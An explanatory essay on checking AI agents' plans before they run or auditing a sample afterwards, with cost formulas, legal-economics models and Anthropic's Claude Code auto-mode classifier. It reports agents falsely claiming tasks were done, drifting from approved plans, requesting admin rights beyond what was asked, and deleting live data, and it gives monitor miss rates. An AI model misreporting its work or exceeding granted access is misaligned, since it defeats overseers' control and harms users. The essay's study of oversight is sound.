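# Approving AI-Generated Plans Before They Run or Auditing a Sample Afterwards

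## Two ways to check an AI system's plans

Organisations now let AI systems pay invoices, change software and answer customers on their behalf. Some of what these systems propose is wrong, and an organisation has two chances to find the mistakes. It can examine each plan before the system carries it out and stop the bad ones, or it can let the plans run and examine some of them later. Economists and lawyers call the earlier check *ex ante* and the later one *ex post*, Latin for "from before" and "from after".

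### One plan, before and after

Suppose an online shop sends out a batch of kettles late. The AI system that handles its customer service reads the complaints, looks up the orders, and proposes to refund the delivery charge to 40 customers and email each an apology. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists retrieving order histories, processing refunds and modifying orders among the usual tasks of AI customer-service agents.

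If the shop relies on approval, the proposal goes to a member of staff and no money moves until she answers. She sees 40 names, 40 amounts and the text of the email. She notices that three of the customers phoned last week and already have their money back. She removes them, softens a sentence in the email and approves the rest. The mistake has taken up ten minutes of her time, and the other 37 customers have had to wait, possibly for a whole weekend if the proposal arrived on a Friday evening.

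If the shop relies on audit, the same plan runs immediately, and all 40 customers have their refund and their apology within a minute. The following week, an auditor checks a sample of the completed plans against the shop's records. If this plan is in the sample, he finds the three double refunds. The shop can then ask for the money back or write it off, and it can fix whatever made the system miss refunds made by telephone, but it can't unsend the emails. If the plan isn't in the sample, the double refunds stay in the accounts until somebody happens to notice them.

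A *plan* here is a proposed action or series of actions, specific enough for someone to check before anyone carries it out. The list of names and amounts, with the email attached, is a plan, while "Compensate the people with late kettles" is only a goal.

An *AI agent* is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running commands or sending messages. Nannini and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act does not define the term. According to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), there is no consensus on a definition, although agents usually have some independence in planning and acting over several steps. The use of tools is the part of the definition that matters for checking. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes a language model as one part of a larger system,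 in which the model proposes actions, the surrounding software (the "harness") mediates them, and the outside world changes as a result. An approval step sits in the harness, where ordinary software can hold the model's instruction before it reaches the bank. An audit also depends on the harness, which produces the log.

*Ex ante approval* is a check that a plan must pass before anyone carries it out, and an *ex post audit* is a check made after the plan has run. A *sampled audit* covers only some plans, which the auditors choose at random or by a stated rule. The *audit rate* is the share of completed plans that auditors examine. For either check, the *catch rate* is the share of the bad plans examined that the reviewer identifies as bad, so an approver who sees 50 bad plans and stops 30 has a catch rate of 60%. When auditors sample at random, multiplying the audit rate by the catch rate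 gives the share of all bad plans they can expect to find, which is 8% for an audit rate of 10% and a catch rate of 80%.

An approver judges the plan an agent has written down, but the agent may then do something else. IMDA lists drift from an earlier plan among the risks of agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers still treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its behaviour. An auditor can check what happened, provided he does not rely on the agent's own account. Nannini and colleagues cite a study in which deployed agents reported tasks as complete when the state of the underlying system contradicted them. The shop's auditor should therefore read the payment provider's records, not the agent's summary of them.

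### When, how many, and by whom

An organisation can decide three things independently when it checks an AI system's plans: when the check happens, what share of plans it covers, and whether a person or a program does it. The terms "approval" and "audit" obscure this because "approval" suggests a person reading every plan beforehand, and "audit" a person reading a few afterwards.

| When | Share of plans | Who checks | At the shop |
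|---|---|---|---|
| Before | All | Person | Staff approve every batch of refunds |
| Before | Some | Person | Staff approve only batches worth more than £500 |
| Before | All | Program | Software refuses any refund larger than the original payment |
| After | All | Person | A supervisor reads every completed batch the next morning |
| After | All | Program | Software matches each refund to an order overnight |
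| After | Some | Person | An auditor examines one batch in ten |

Programs use little human attention, so they can check every plan. But a fixed rule catches only the problems its author foresaw. The rule about the original payment would have let the double refunds through, because a delivery charge refunded twice is still less than the price of a kettle. A second AI model used as a checker might notice more, but it might also make mistakes.

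Official guidance sometimes combines these questions into a single scale. IMDA describes four levels of human involvement. At the first, a person reviews and approves every action. At the second, the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment. At the third, it needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as deleting a database or paying more than a set amount. At the fourth, it needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions afterwards. The share of actions that a person approves falls with each level. Audit appears only at the last level, but it can also be used alongside approval. For example, a shop could require approval for large refunds and audit a sample of the small ones.

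Some checks happen partway through a plan. The shop could let the agent issue five refunds, check them, and then let it issue the other 35. The shop would be auditing the first five and approving the rest. This works for any plan that divides into steps.

### Separate jobs for proposing, evaluating and executing

Both checks require a plan to inspect. If an AI system forms its plans internally and acts on them directly, an approver has nothing to approve and an auditor can examine only the results. In *The Open Agency Model*, Eric Drexler calls such a system a unitary agent and proposes an alternative, the *open agency*, in which proposing, evaluating and executing plans are separate jobs.

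People prompt several generative models with a goal, and the models produce competing plans. Independent critics compare the plans and help select one. Other agents, each with a limited task, a budget and a schedule, carry out the chosen plan in small steps. Independent monitors follow what happens, and their findings lead to changes in the plan. Drexler has large projects in mind, such as building a factory or developing a drug, and he accepts that a single agent may do well at a narrow task like driving a car. But he thinks the pattern already fits small jobs too. For example, an AI system can suggest itineraries and advise on them, which leaves only the bounded task of making the reservations.

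Ex ante approval comes between evaluation and execution, and ex post audit is part of monitoring. At the shop, one model might draft three ways to compensate the kettle customers, and a second might compare them with the refund policy. The staff member picks one, and a payment program with no discretion then issues the refunds. The auditor reports findings to whoever maintains the drafting model.

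Drexler stresses that these are roles, and that one very capable model could in principle fill any or all of them. But a model that left the telephone refunds out of the plan may well miss them again when it evaluates the plan, which is a reason to take seriously his call for diverse, independent critics.

The design also makes plans at least partly readable. One component must pass the plan to another, so the plan must be in a form that something other than its author can interpret. Drexler says a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. A commenter on the essay replied that engineers would also need to study the model's internal activity for evidence that the plan is not deceptive. This objection is stronger against approval than against auditing, because an approver has little more than the text to judge, while an auditor can also see the plan's consequences.

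Other commenters doubted that open agencies would be fast or cheap enough to be useful. One defender guessed that they would need 10 to 20 times the computing hardware, and thought that AI systems would have to do most of the evaluating, since people cannot read terabytes of machine instructions. Another reader pointed out that choosing one plan out of four billion conveys only about 32 bits, or four bytes, of information about what the chooser wants, while the plan itself may be kilobytes long. By the same reasoning, a bare yes or no conveys at most one bit, much less than the edits made by the staff member who struck out three names and rewrote a sentence.

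The comment that most weakens Drexler's contrast is that engineers could add the same budgets and human gatekeeping to a unitary agent. They probably could, because checking plans requires a written plan and a point at which someone can stop it, and an organisation can have both without adopting the rest of the design.

### What current guidance asks

Current guidance does not recommend that people approve every action an AI agent takes. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) drew up the 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, and a companion report on managing agents. They write that as chains of action grow longer, "it becomes impossible for humans to approve each action." They list four alternatives: approval checkpoints at defined moments, monitoring while the agent works, review of actions in batches, and oversight with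 the help of other AI systems. The choice should depend on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and developers can relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable.

Commercial products already work somewhat like this. Bengio and colleagues describe OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent that asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Software from the company LangChain lets a person approve, edit or reject each use of a tool. Bengio and colleagues also report that both Anthropic and Perplexity identify approval fatigue as a core weakness, because people who see many prompts begin to approve them without reading.

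IMDA likewise says continuous human oversight of all agent workflows is impractical at scale. It asks organisations to set checkpoints for human approval, for example before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It then asks them to audit the approvers by tracking how often they override the agent and how long they take to respond. An approver who accepts every batch of refunds in two seconds, for example, is probably not reading them.

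European law leaves more to judgement. Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires oversight in proportion to a system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The people in charge must be able to monitor the system, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article contains no general duty to approve each action. The closest it comes is a rule for remote biometric identification, under which at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. These rules do not yet apply. They are due to take effect on 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to the Commission's *Timeline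 for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The kettle shop would normally fall outside them anyway. On Nannini and colleagues' reading, a customer-service agent becomes high-risk only when it feeds into something like credit or insurance decisions.

Nannini and colleagues argue that Article 14 may nonetheless require retrospective review, real-time monitoring with the power to intervene, and continuous monitoring of the whole system for agents. They regard retrospective review alone as inadequate when an action is irreversible and the remaining risk to health, safety or fundamental rights is unacceptable. Their examples of irreversible actions include emails to third parties and financial transactions, both of which are in the shop's plan. But they see no duty to approve even an irreversible action in advance if the remaining risk is acceptable, as it surely is for a mistaken apology about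 a late kettle.

They also suggest making approval less of a bottleneck by having the software hold back only the steps that depend on the one awaiting a decision. If a refund is waiting for approval, the email announcing it has to wait too, but refunds to other customers can go ahead.

Spain's data protection authority offers a blunter test, which Nannini and colleagues also describe. An agent should have human oversight if it takes untrusted input, has access to sensitive data and acts autonomously in ways that affect individuals. An agent that reads customers' emails, opens their payment records and sends them money arguably does all three. Under this test, a person should be involved, but the test doesn't specify whether that should happen before or after the refunds are sent.

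### Where to spend attention

Mitchell and colleagues emphasise that agents produce material faster than people can meaningfully review it. Suppose the shop's agent produces 1,000 plans a week, 20 of them bad, and the staff have 20 hours a week for checking. If they review every plan before it runs, they have 72 seconds for each. Auditing a random 100 afterwards gives them twelve minutes per plan, which is enough to open the customers' records, but nobody looks at the other 900.

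If twelve minutes is enough to catch 90% of the bad plans in the sample, which will contain two on average, the auditors will find an average of 1.8 of the 20. Approval will find more if the hurried reviewers catch more than 9% of the bad plans, and it will find them before the money has gone out. Judged by the number of bad plans caught, approval looks like a much better use of the 20 hours, but that measure excludes the delay to the 980 good plans and what an auditor can learn in twelve minutes. If an auditor discovers why the agent misses telephone refunds, one repair prevents the same mistake in every later plan.

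Whether approval or audit is the better use of limited attention depends on the plan, above all on whether anyone can undo the action and how much harm it can do.

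## What decides between approval and audit

A short calculation shows how much reversibility and harm each matter. It compares the average loss per plan from approving every plan in advance with that from letting every plan run and auditing some afterwards. The loss includes both the work of checking and the harm done by bad plans that get through.

### The cost of each policy

Suppose a share *p* of an AI system's plans are bad, and each bad plan does *H* dollars of harm if it runs and nobody corrects it.

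Under approval, a review costs *c* per plan and the wait costs another *w*. The reviewer has a catch rate of *d*, and the bad plans she misses go ahead. She also stops a share *f* of the good plans by mistake. Each of these *false blocks* loses the value of a good plan, *v*. The average cost per plan is:

Approval cost = c + w + (1 − p)fv + p(1 − d)H

Under audit, the audit rate is *s*, each audit costs *k*, and the auditors have a catch rate of *e*. When they find a bad plan, the organisation can still undo part of the harm. This part is the *recoverable share*, *r*. It is close to 100% if customers will return a double refund, and close to zero if the agent has emailed one customer's medical details to another. The average cost per plan is:

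Audit cost = sk + pH(1 − s·e·r)

Setting the two equal, and ignoring false blocks for now, gives the *break-even harm*, the harm per bad plan above which approval costs less than audit:

Break-even harm = (c + w − sk) / (p(d − s·e·r))

The numerator is how much more approval costs than audit in staff time and delay. The denominator is the extra share of harm that approval prevents, multiplied by the share of plans that are bad. If auditors cost less than reviewers and undo as much harm as reviewers would have prevented, audit is cheaper however harmful a bad plan is.

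Take an agent that gets one plan in 100 wrong. Checking a plan costs $5 whether it happens before or after, the delay costs $10, and either kind of checker catches 80% of the bad plans examined. The break-even harm is then:

| Audit rate | If nothing is recoverable | If 90% is recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1,844 | $1,931 |
| 25% | $1,719 | $2,218 |
| 50% | $1,563 | $2,841 |
| 100% | $1,250 | $12,500 |

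At an audit rate of 5%, recoverability hardly matters. Auditors find only 4% of the bad plans (5% × 80%), so an organisation that can undo 90% of the harm it discovers recovers just 3.6% of the total. If auditors examine every plan, the organisation recovers 72%, close to the 80% that approval prevents, so approval is worth its extra cost only if a bad plan does more than $12,500 of harm. Reversibility is therefore a weak reason to leave an action to a sampled audit, because someone has to notice a mistake before it can be reversed.

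Recovery also depends on the *detection delay*, the time between an action and the discovery that it was wrong. The recoverable share of the harm usually shrinks as this delay grows. Suppose auditors check every plan, and the organisation could undo 90% of the harm on the same day but only 45% a week later. A week's delay would then lower the break-even harm from $12,500 to $2,273.

The error rate matters as much as anything in the table. If the agent gets one plan in 1,000 wrong instead of one in 100, every break-even figure is ten times as high, which supports the common advice to relax approval as an agent proves reliable. False blocks also raise the break-even harm, but by less. If reviewers wrongly stop 2% of good plans worth $100 each, the $1,931 figure rises to $2,190.

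### What a small sample is for

By this calculation, auditing 5% of plans is never the best policy. If 90% of the harm is recoverable, each audit costs $5 and recovers 0.72% of *H* on average (1% × 80% × 90%), however many plans have already been audited. When a bad plan does less than $694 of harm, the average audit recovers less than it costs, so the organisation should audit none. Between $694 and $12,500 it should audit every plan, and above $12,500 approval is cheaper.

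An organisation that audits a small sample therefore needs some other reason. It may have too few auditors to check more. It may want to estimate the error rate, as factories do. Or, like tax authorities, it may want *deterrence*, which means that people behave better because they expect audits and penalties.

The organisation may also want to find faults that affect many plans at once, and the formula undervalues a sample for this purpose. Suppose the agent produces 1,000 plans a week and each bad one does $500 of harm. Auditing 50 of them costs $250 and recovers about $180. But if the auditors discover a fault that accounts for half the errors, and an engineer fixes it, the organisation saves $2,500 a week from then on. It can also search its records for earlier plans with the same fault. If 50 plans share a fault, a 5% audit with an 80% catch rate has an 87% chance of finding at least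 one of them, which can lead to the other 49. This assumes that the auditor has an independent 80% chance of catching the fault in each plan he audits, but an auditor who doesn't recognise this type of error will miss every instance.

Approvers can discover faults too, and in this example they see about eight errors a week, while the auditors find one every two or three weeks. The advantage of auditing a sample is that it costs $250 a week, compared with $15,000 for the review and delay of approval.

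### Errors that need no auditor

Some bad plans come to light without an audit, because customers complain, payments bounce or software crashes. Suppose half of the bad plans that run are discovered this way, early enough for the organisation to undo 90% of the harm. With a 5% audit, the break-even harm then rises from $1,931 to $3,495. If nine in ten are discovered this way, it rises to $9,939. If none of the harm can be undone, it stays at $1,844, because discovering a bad plan after it has run doesn't help.

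Waiting for harm also saves on checking. Shavell's *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (2012) gives the example of restaurants that can each install sprinklers for $2,000, which cuts the long-term risk of a $100,000 fire from 4% to 1%. Inspecting every restaurant for sprinklers costs the authorities $500 each. If a court investigates only after a fire, and makes owners without sprinklers pay for the damage, owners will install them anyway, because going without has an expected cost of $4,000. The court then has to investigate only 1% of restaurants, which costs an average of $5 across all of them.

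Random inspection would narrow the gap, but Shavell shows that investigating after harm keeps an advantage. When more restaurants install sprinklers, there are fewer fires to investigate, but inspectors must still inspect as often as before. He adds that investigations after harm can be more thorough because they are rare.

The argument depends on harm coming to light without an audit, as a fire does, but many mistakes by AI systems don't. With the late kettles, a customer who gets no refund will probably write in, but a customer who gets two has little reason to. A company that relies on complaints will hear about underpayments but not overpayments, so it should direct its audits at the mistakes that nobody has a motive to report.

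### One very bad plan

The break-even harm is an average across bad plans, and an average can look tolerable even if one plan in many thousands is ruinous. *Maximum harm*, the worst loss a single action can cause, must therefore be considered separately.

Suppose each plan has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance that 100,000 plans all avoid one is 0.99999 to the power of 100,000, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe. An agent that produces 1,000 plans a week would produce that many in under two years. Approval that catches 80% of catastrophic plans reduces the chance to 18%, but few companies would accept even that risk to their survival.

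Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 million and an ordinary bad plan costs $200. If one plan in 100 is bad and one bad plan in 1,000 is catastrophic, the average harm per bad plan is about $1,200. That is below the break-even figure for a 5% audit, so auditing is cheaper on average. A company with billions in the bank can reasonably act on that average, but one with $300,000 can't, because the first catastrophe would bankrupt it and it would never collect the savings from all the plans that went well.

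People can often tell which plans could do great harm, such as those that can delete the customer database, without knowing whether the agent has made a mistake. If only 2,000 of the 100,000 plans can cause the catastrophe, requiring approval for just those costs $30,000 in review and delay and prevents an expected $800,000 of loss. Requiring approval for all 100,000 costs $1.5 million. It may be cheaper still to reduce the maximum harm, for example by capping payments or keeping a backup that the agent can't reach.

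### Harm greater than anyone can pay

Lawmakers face a similar choice between making people follow safety rules in advance and holding them liable afterwards for the harm they cause. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether those responsible could pay for the harm in full, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to administer.

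*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) shows the trade-off between regulation and liability mathematically. The regulator can't tell how much harm each party might do, so it sets one standard of care to suit the average. That standard requires too much precaution from low-risk parties and may let high-risk parties take too little. Liability avoids this problem because each party knows its own risk and can adjust its precautions to match. But a party with assets *y*, which faces a lawsuit with probability *q* after doing harm *h*, expects to pay only *q* times the smaller of *h* and *y*. If a party could do $10 million of damage, has $1 million and would face a lawsuit half the time, it will take only the precautions appropriate to a harm of $500,000.

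Lawyers call someone who can't pay the full amount they owe "judgment proof", and Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, notes that firms can be judgment proof too. Besides taking too little care, judgment-proof parties engage in the harmful activity too often, because they don't expect to pay for all the harm it causes (Shavell, 2005).

In Shavell's model, liability alone works best if everyone can pay and always faces a lawsuit. If liability creates a weaker incentive, combining it with a regulatory standard is best. The standard can then be lower than it would be without liability, because the riskier parties will choose to exceed it. If the incentive is very weak, liability adds nothing and regulation alone must control the risk. Shavell thinks actual law broadly follows this pattern, and that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment "ought to be directly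 constrained in important ways".

This matters for the break-even calculation because a company will use its own losses for *H*. If its AI system could do $10 million of damage to other people and the company can pay only $1 million, its figure for that harm is at least 90% too low. It may then rationally choose audit when society would be better off with approval, and telling it to be more careful won't change its calculation. A regulator, an insurer or a customer therefore has good reason to insist on approval, even though the company's own calculation supports audit.

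### Learning by letting something run

The formula treats every plan separately. Organisations also make larger decisions, such as whether to let an AI system handle a new type of complaint, and they may learn the answer only by trying it.

Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, model this choice over two periods. A regulator decides whether to allow an activity without knowing if it will be good or bad for society. If the regulator allows it, it learns the answer in the first period and can then let the activity continue or order the firm to undo it at a cost. They prove that the regulator should block the activity in advance only if it expects more harm than good and the cost of undoing the activity is above a threshold.

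For example, suppose a new use of the AI system is equally likely to gain $100 a month or lose $120 a month, and the trial month would be followed by five more. On average it loses $10 a month, so a reviewer who considers only the average will reject it. But if the trial goes well, the company gains another $500, and if it goes badly, the company can stop. The trial is worth $240 on average (a $10 loss in the first month plus half of the $500), minus half the cost of undoing it. The company should go ahead unless undoing it would cost more than $480. This threshold rises if more months would follow the trial or if the result is more uncertain, because both make the information more valuable.

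This is the best argument for letting plans run, but it applies only when the organisation will learn something it can use again. A routine task it has already done thousands of times, such as issuing a refund, will teach it little.

Ottaviani and Wickelgren also describe how firms respond to the prospect of a later review. Some will behave better to avoid a reversal, some will not start a worthwhile activity because they fear having to undo it, and some will deliberately make reversal harder. Their example is Facebook, which regulators allowed to buy WhatsApp in 2014. It later began to integrate the two services, which made a break-up harder. An AI system can also make reversal harder without anyone intending it. If an agent changes a supplier's bank details and other agents then send 500 payments to the new account, undoing the change means undoing the payments as well. An organisation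 that plans to rely on audit should limit how much later work depends on actions it has not yet checked.

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) allows for testing before an activity begins. Tests cost money but do no harm. After the launch, information is free, but a bad activity does harm in the meantime. The ideal policy has three thresholds for the probability that the activity is good. For example, a planner might give up on testing if the probability fell to 20%, launch at 80%, and withdraw a launched activity at 40%. At 60%, she would keep testing an activity that had not launched but leave a launched one running. So it can be consistent to refuse permission for a new use of AI while allowing an existing one backed by the same evidence.

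With no regulation or liability, the firm in this model launches immediately and never withdraws, because it earns the same income whether the activity is good or bad and other people suffer the harm. Making the firm pay for all the harm solves the problem if it also receives all the benefits, but often other people share them. A vaccine, for instance, protects people who never buy it. A firm that pays for all the harm but gets only part of the benefit will give up on testing too early and withdraw too early. Henry and colleagues conclude that approval, backed by the power to order withdrawal, is better than liability when the benefits to others are large and worse when they are small. They see this pattern in practice, where ordinary products face little approval and a lot of liability, while drugs face years of trials and then few lawsuits.

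Their case for approval is mainly about keeping firms willing to invest in tests. It concerns permission for a whole activity, so a manager can't use it to decide whether to read 40 refunds before they go out. It also assumes that test results are public, and approval is much less reliable when a developer can withhold bad results.

### Whether the auditor will bother

An audit policy works only if someone carries out the audits, and an auditor who has already seen a good result may not want to look further. Strausz (2005), in *Timing of Verification Procedures*, studies this problem by comparing an employer who checks on a worker during the job with one who decides afterwards whether to check. The comparison isolates the effect of seeing the outcome first, although neither employer approves a plan in advance.

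If the employer can commit to a checking policy, checking afterwards is never worse, because she can ignore the outcome and check as often as she would have during the job. If she can't commit, she will be tempted to skip the check whenever the job succeeds, so a lazy worker who gets lucky escapes. Suppose the effort costs the worker $100 and a lazy worker succeeds 60% of the time anyway. If the employer audits only failures, she catches laziness 40% of the time, so the worker must stand to lose at least $250 to make the effort worthwhile. With constant checking during the job, he would need to stand to lose only $100. Strausz finds that checking during the job is strictly better when the employer can't set the stakes high enough for audits of failures to work.

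When the stakes are higher, auditing failed work can be very effective. In the model, the threat of an audit is enough to make the worker do the job properly, so the employer never has to audit anyone. This result assumes that proper work never fails and that the worker cares about the money. An AI agent may not respond to the threat in the same way, although the people who build and supervise it might.

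The point about commitment carries over more easily. An organisation can use software to choose the sample at random and keep each file open until an auditor records a finding, so the auditor can't skip plans that seem to have gone well. But it can't as easily make him check carefully. Strausz gives unobservable effort as one reason employers can't commit to checking, and the same applies to an approver who clicks "yes".

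### Cheap checks and careless ones

The catch rate falls when reviewers hurry, although the formula treats it as fixed. Suppose a company cuts the cost of each review from $5 to $1 by allowing less time for it, and the catch rate drops from 80% to 30%. Compared with no checking, the break-even harm of approval rises from $1,875 to $3,667. The company saves $4 per plan, but each plan still waits in the queue at a cost of $10, and approval now prevents much less harm. If reviewers are going to skim, it is often better to let low-risk plans run without review and check the others properly.

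Using a program as the checker changes the calculation, because it can check a plan without delaying it. Suppose 1% of plans are bad, and a program catches only 30% of them at a cost of one cent per plan checked. If it never blocks a good plan, it is worth running whenever a bad plan does more than $3.33 of harm. If it wrongly blocks 1% of good plans worth $100 each, that threshold rises to $333. Nearly all of the program's cost then comes from the good plans it blocks, so its designers should reduce false blocks before trying to make it cheaper to run.

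## AI coding agents: permission prompts, automatic checks and finished work

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls in a large sample of agent activity. A *tool call* is one use of a tool, such as running a command or sending an email. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made approval by a program, instead of by a person, the normal check on its coding agent, Claude Code. It has published figures on how well each method works.

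### From permission prompts to auto mode

A programmer describes a task to Claude Code in ordinary language, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands until it has finished. By default, it used to ask before running a command or changing a file. Users developed approval fatigue and accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A few months later, they accepted 97%, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

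In auto mode, which Anthropic launched in March 2026, a second AI model called the classifier allows or blocks an action before it runs. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August. According to *Permission modes*, Anthropic's current documentation for the product, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor now start in auto mode on every plan. Scripted sessions still start in manual mode, as do sessions at organisations that use the settings for HIPAA, the American health privacy law.

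Auto mode is still ex ante approval, because a blocked command never runs. It is sometimes mistaken for a move from approval to audit because the person no longer has to say yes. Anthropic changed who does the checking and made it practical to repeat the check hundreds of times a day.

### What the classifier checks

Claude Code first applies the user's rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. It ignores very broad permissions, such as one that lets the agent run any Python program, because they would let dangerous commands skip the classifier. It then lets the agent read files and edit files in the project folder, except for a few protected ones. Almost everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands and anything that uses the network.

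| Action | What normally happens in auto mode |
|---|---|
| Read a file, or edit one in the project folder | It runs without a check by the classifier |
| Push new changes to the project's own repository | The classifier allows it |
| Force-push, which can overwrite the repository's history | The classifier blocks it |
| Change the structure of a live database | The classifier blocks it |
| Merge a code change that no person has approved | The classifier blocks it |

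Most of these defaults depend on whether an action can be undone. Programmers keep their work under version control, which stores earlier versions of each file, so they can undo a bad edit after reading it. An ordinary push adds to that history, but a force-push can destroy part of it. Claude Code checks for work not yet saved to the history before running a command that would discard it, and passes the result to the classifier.

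The classifier's decision also depends on what the user asked for. If the user has written "don't push", it blocks a push that it would otherwise allow. Writing "you can force-push" doesn't lift the block on a force-push, because the user hasn't named the branch. An approval normally covers one action, so the agent can't treat permission to delete one thing as permission to delete the next.

Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls, which might contain hostile instructions from a web page. But without those results, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up.

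In the March design, a quick first pass gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. Only the actions it flags get a second, slower check, in which the model reasons about them. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first pass alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. The second check reduced that to 0.4%, but it also raised the share of dangerous actions missed, from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted.

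### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to do the task, or asks the user. The user also sees a notification and can approve a retry. In one case at Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the account. The classifier blocked the command because the role gave far more access than the employee requested.

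After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. A session started by a script may have nobody to ask, so the action doesn't run and the agent continues with the rest of its work. If the classifier fails to return a decision, Claude Code blocks the action.

A false block does little harm because it doesn't end the session. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and the classifier stops 89% of those, as it did in Anthropic's August study, along with 0.4% of the harmless ones. For every 1,000 commands, it will make about four false blocks and 0.9 correct ones, so about four out of five blocks will be mistakes. A person interrupted that often for nothing would probably switch the check off, but an agent tries again.

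### People review the plan and the finished work

Users of auto mode can still check on the agent at two other points, the first of which is before it starts editing. In plan mode, Claude Code explores the project and writes a plan, which the user can edit, approve or send back. After approving the plan, the user can let the agent carry it out in auto mode.

People take approving a plan more seriously than answering individual permission prompts. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to run a command. These rates don't measure how many problems users catch, since a user may reject a safe plan because she prefers a different design, and most commands are harmless. But the difference suggests that people will push back when they're asked about something they understand and care about. One plan might replace 100 prompts, and it explains what the commands are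 for.

People can also review an agent's work when it is finished. At Adobe, agents build and check pricing and promotional web pages, and engineers review their *pull requests* (proposed sets of code changes). At Nuro, research agents work overnight and have pull requests ready for people to review in the morning. That review is an ex post audit of the commands that ran overnight, but it is also an approval step for the code before it joins the shared version.

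The automatic check and the pull request review cover different risks. An engineer who reads a pull request can correct a wrong price before customers see it. But she may not learn from the code that the agent uploaded a confidential file while writing it, and by then she couldn't undo the upload. The automatic check has to stop such actions, while most mistakes in the code can wait for her review.

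### How many dangerous commands people and the classifier stop

Anthropic's main evidence for auto mode comes from a study of 1,053 paid professional testers, which it ran through a research vendor. The testers used Claude Code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it.

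Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Given the same commands, the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

In this study, having people review commands as well as the classifier added almost nothing. If either could have stopped a command, the combined catch rate would have been 89.6%. People caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, about 5%, which suggests that commands that were hard for the classifier to recognise were hard for people too.

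The earlier example assumed that reviewers catch 80% of bad plans and that review and delay cost $15 per plan. With a 5% audit and nothing recoverable, the break-even harm was $1,844. It rises to $10,846 if reviewers catch 13.6%, and to $29,500 at the 5% rate seen after 50 prompts. Clicking "yes" takes much less than $15 of anyone's time, so these figures apply to an organisation that pays for careful review but gets catch rates this low.

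If the one-cent program in the earlier example has the classifier's catch rate and its 0.4% rate of false blocks, and each false block costs $1 while the agent finds another way, the check costs about 1.4 cents per command on average. The 5% audit costs 25 cents per plan, so if each plan is one command, the automatic check is better however little harm a bad command does. Compared with no check at all, it is worth running once a bad command would do $1.57 of harm. If only one command in 10,000 is bad, that threshold rises to about $157, which the harm from deleting a customer's records could easily exceed.

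These results may not carry over fully to ordinary work. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than a programmer whose company's database is at stake. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and people might do even worse with subtle ones. A full comparison would also need to include how often the classifier would have blocked the harmless commands in the same sessions, which Anthropic has not reported.

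Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells Claude Code. It reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but notes that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He wants to run agents without access to data or tools that can do harm, which would reduce the maximum harm regardless of how many dangerous commands are caught.

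### Evidence from real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from users who had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. The agent did severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions.

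This evidence is closer to ordinary use than the experiment, but it is a weaker comparison. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual may have been doing different work. The flagged sessions were also not a random sample. For example, if the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, severe harm would have occurred in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, making auto mode look slightly worse. Anthropic has not published the flagging rates.

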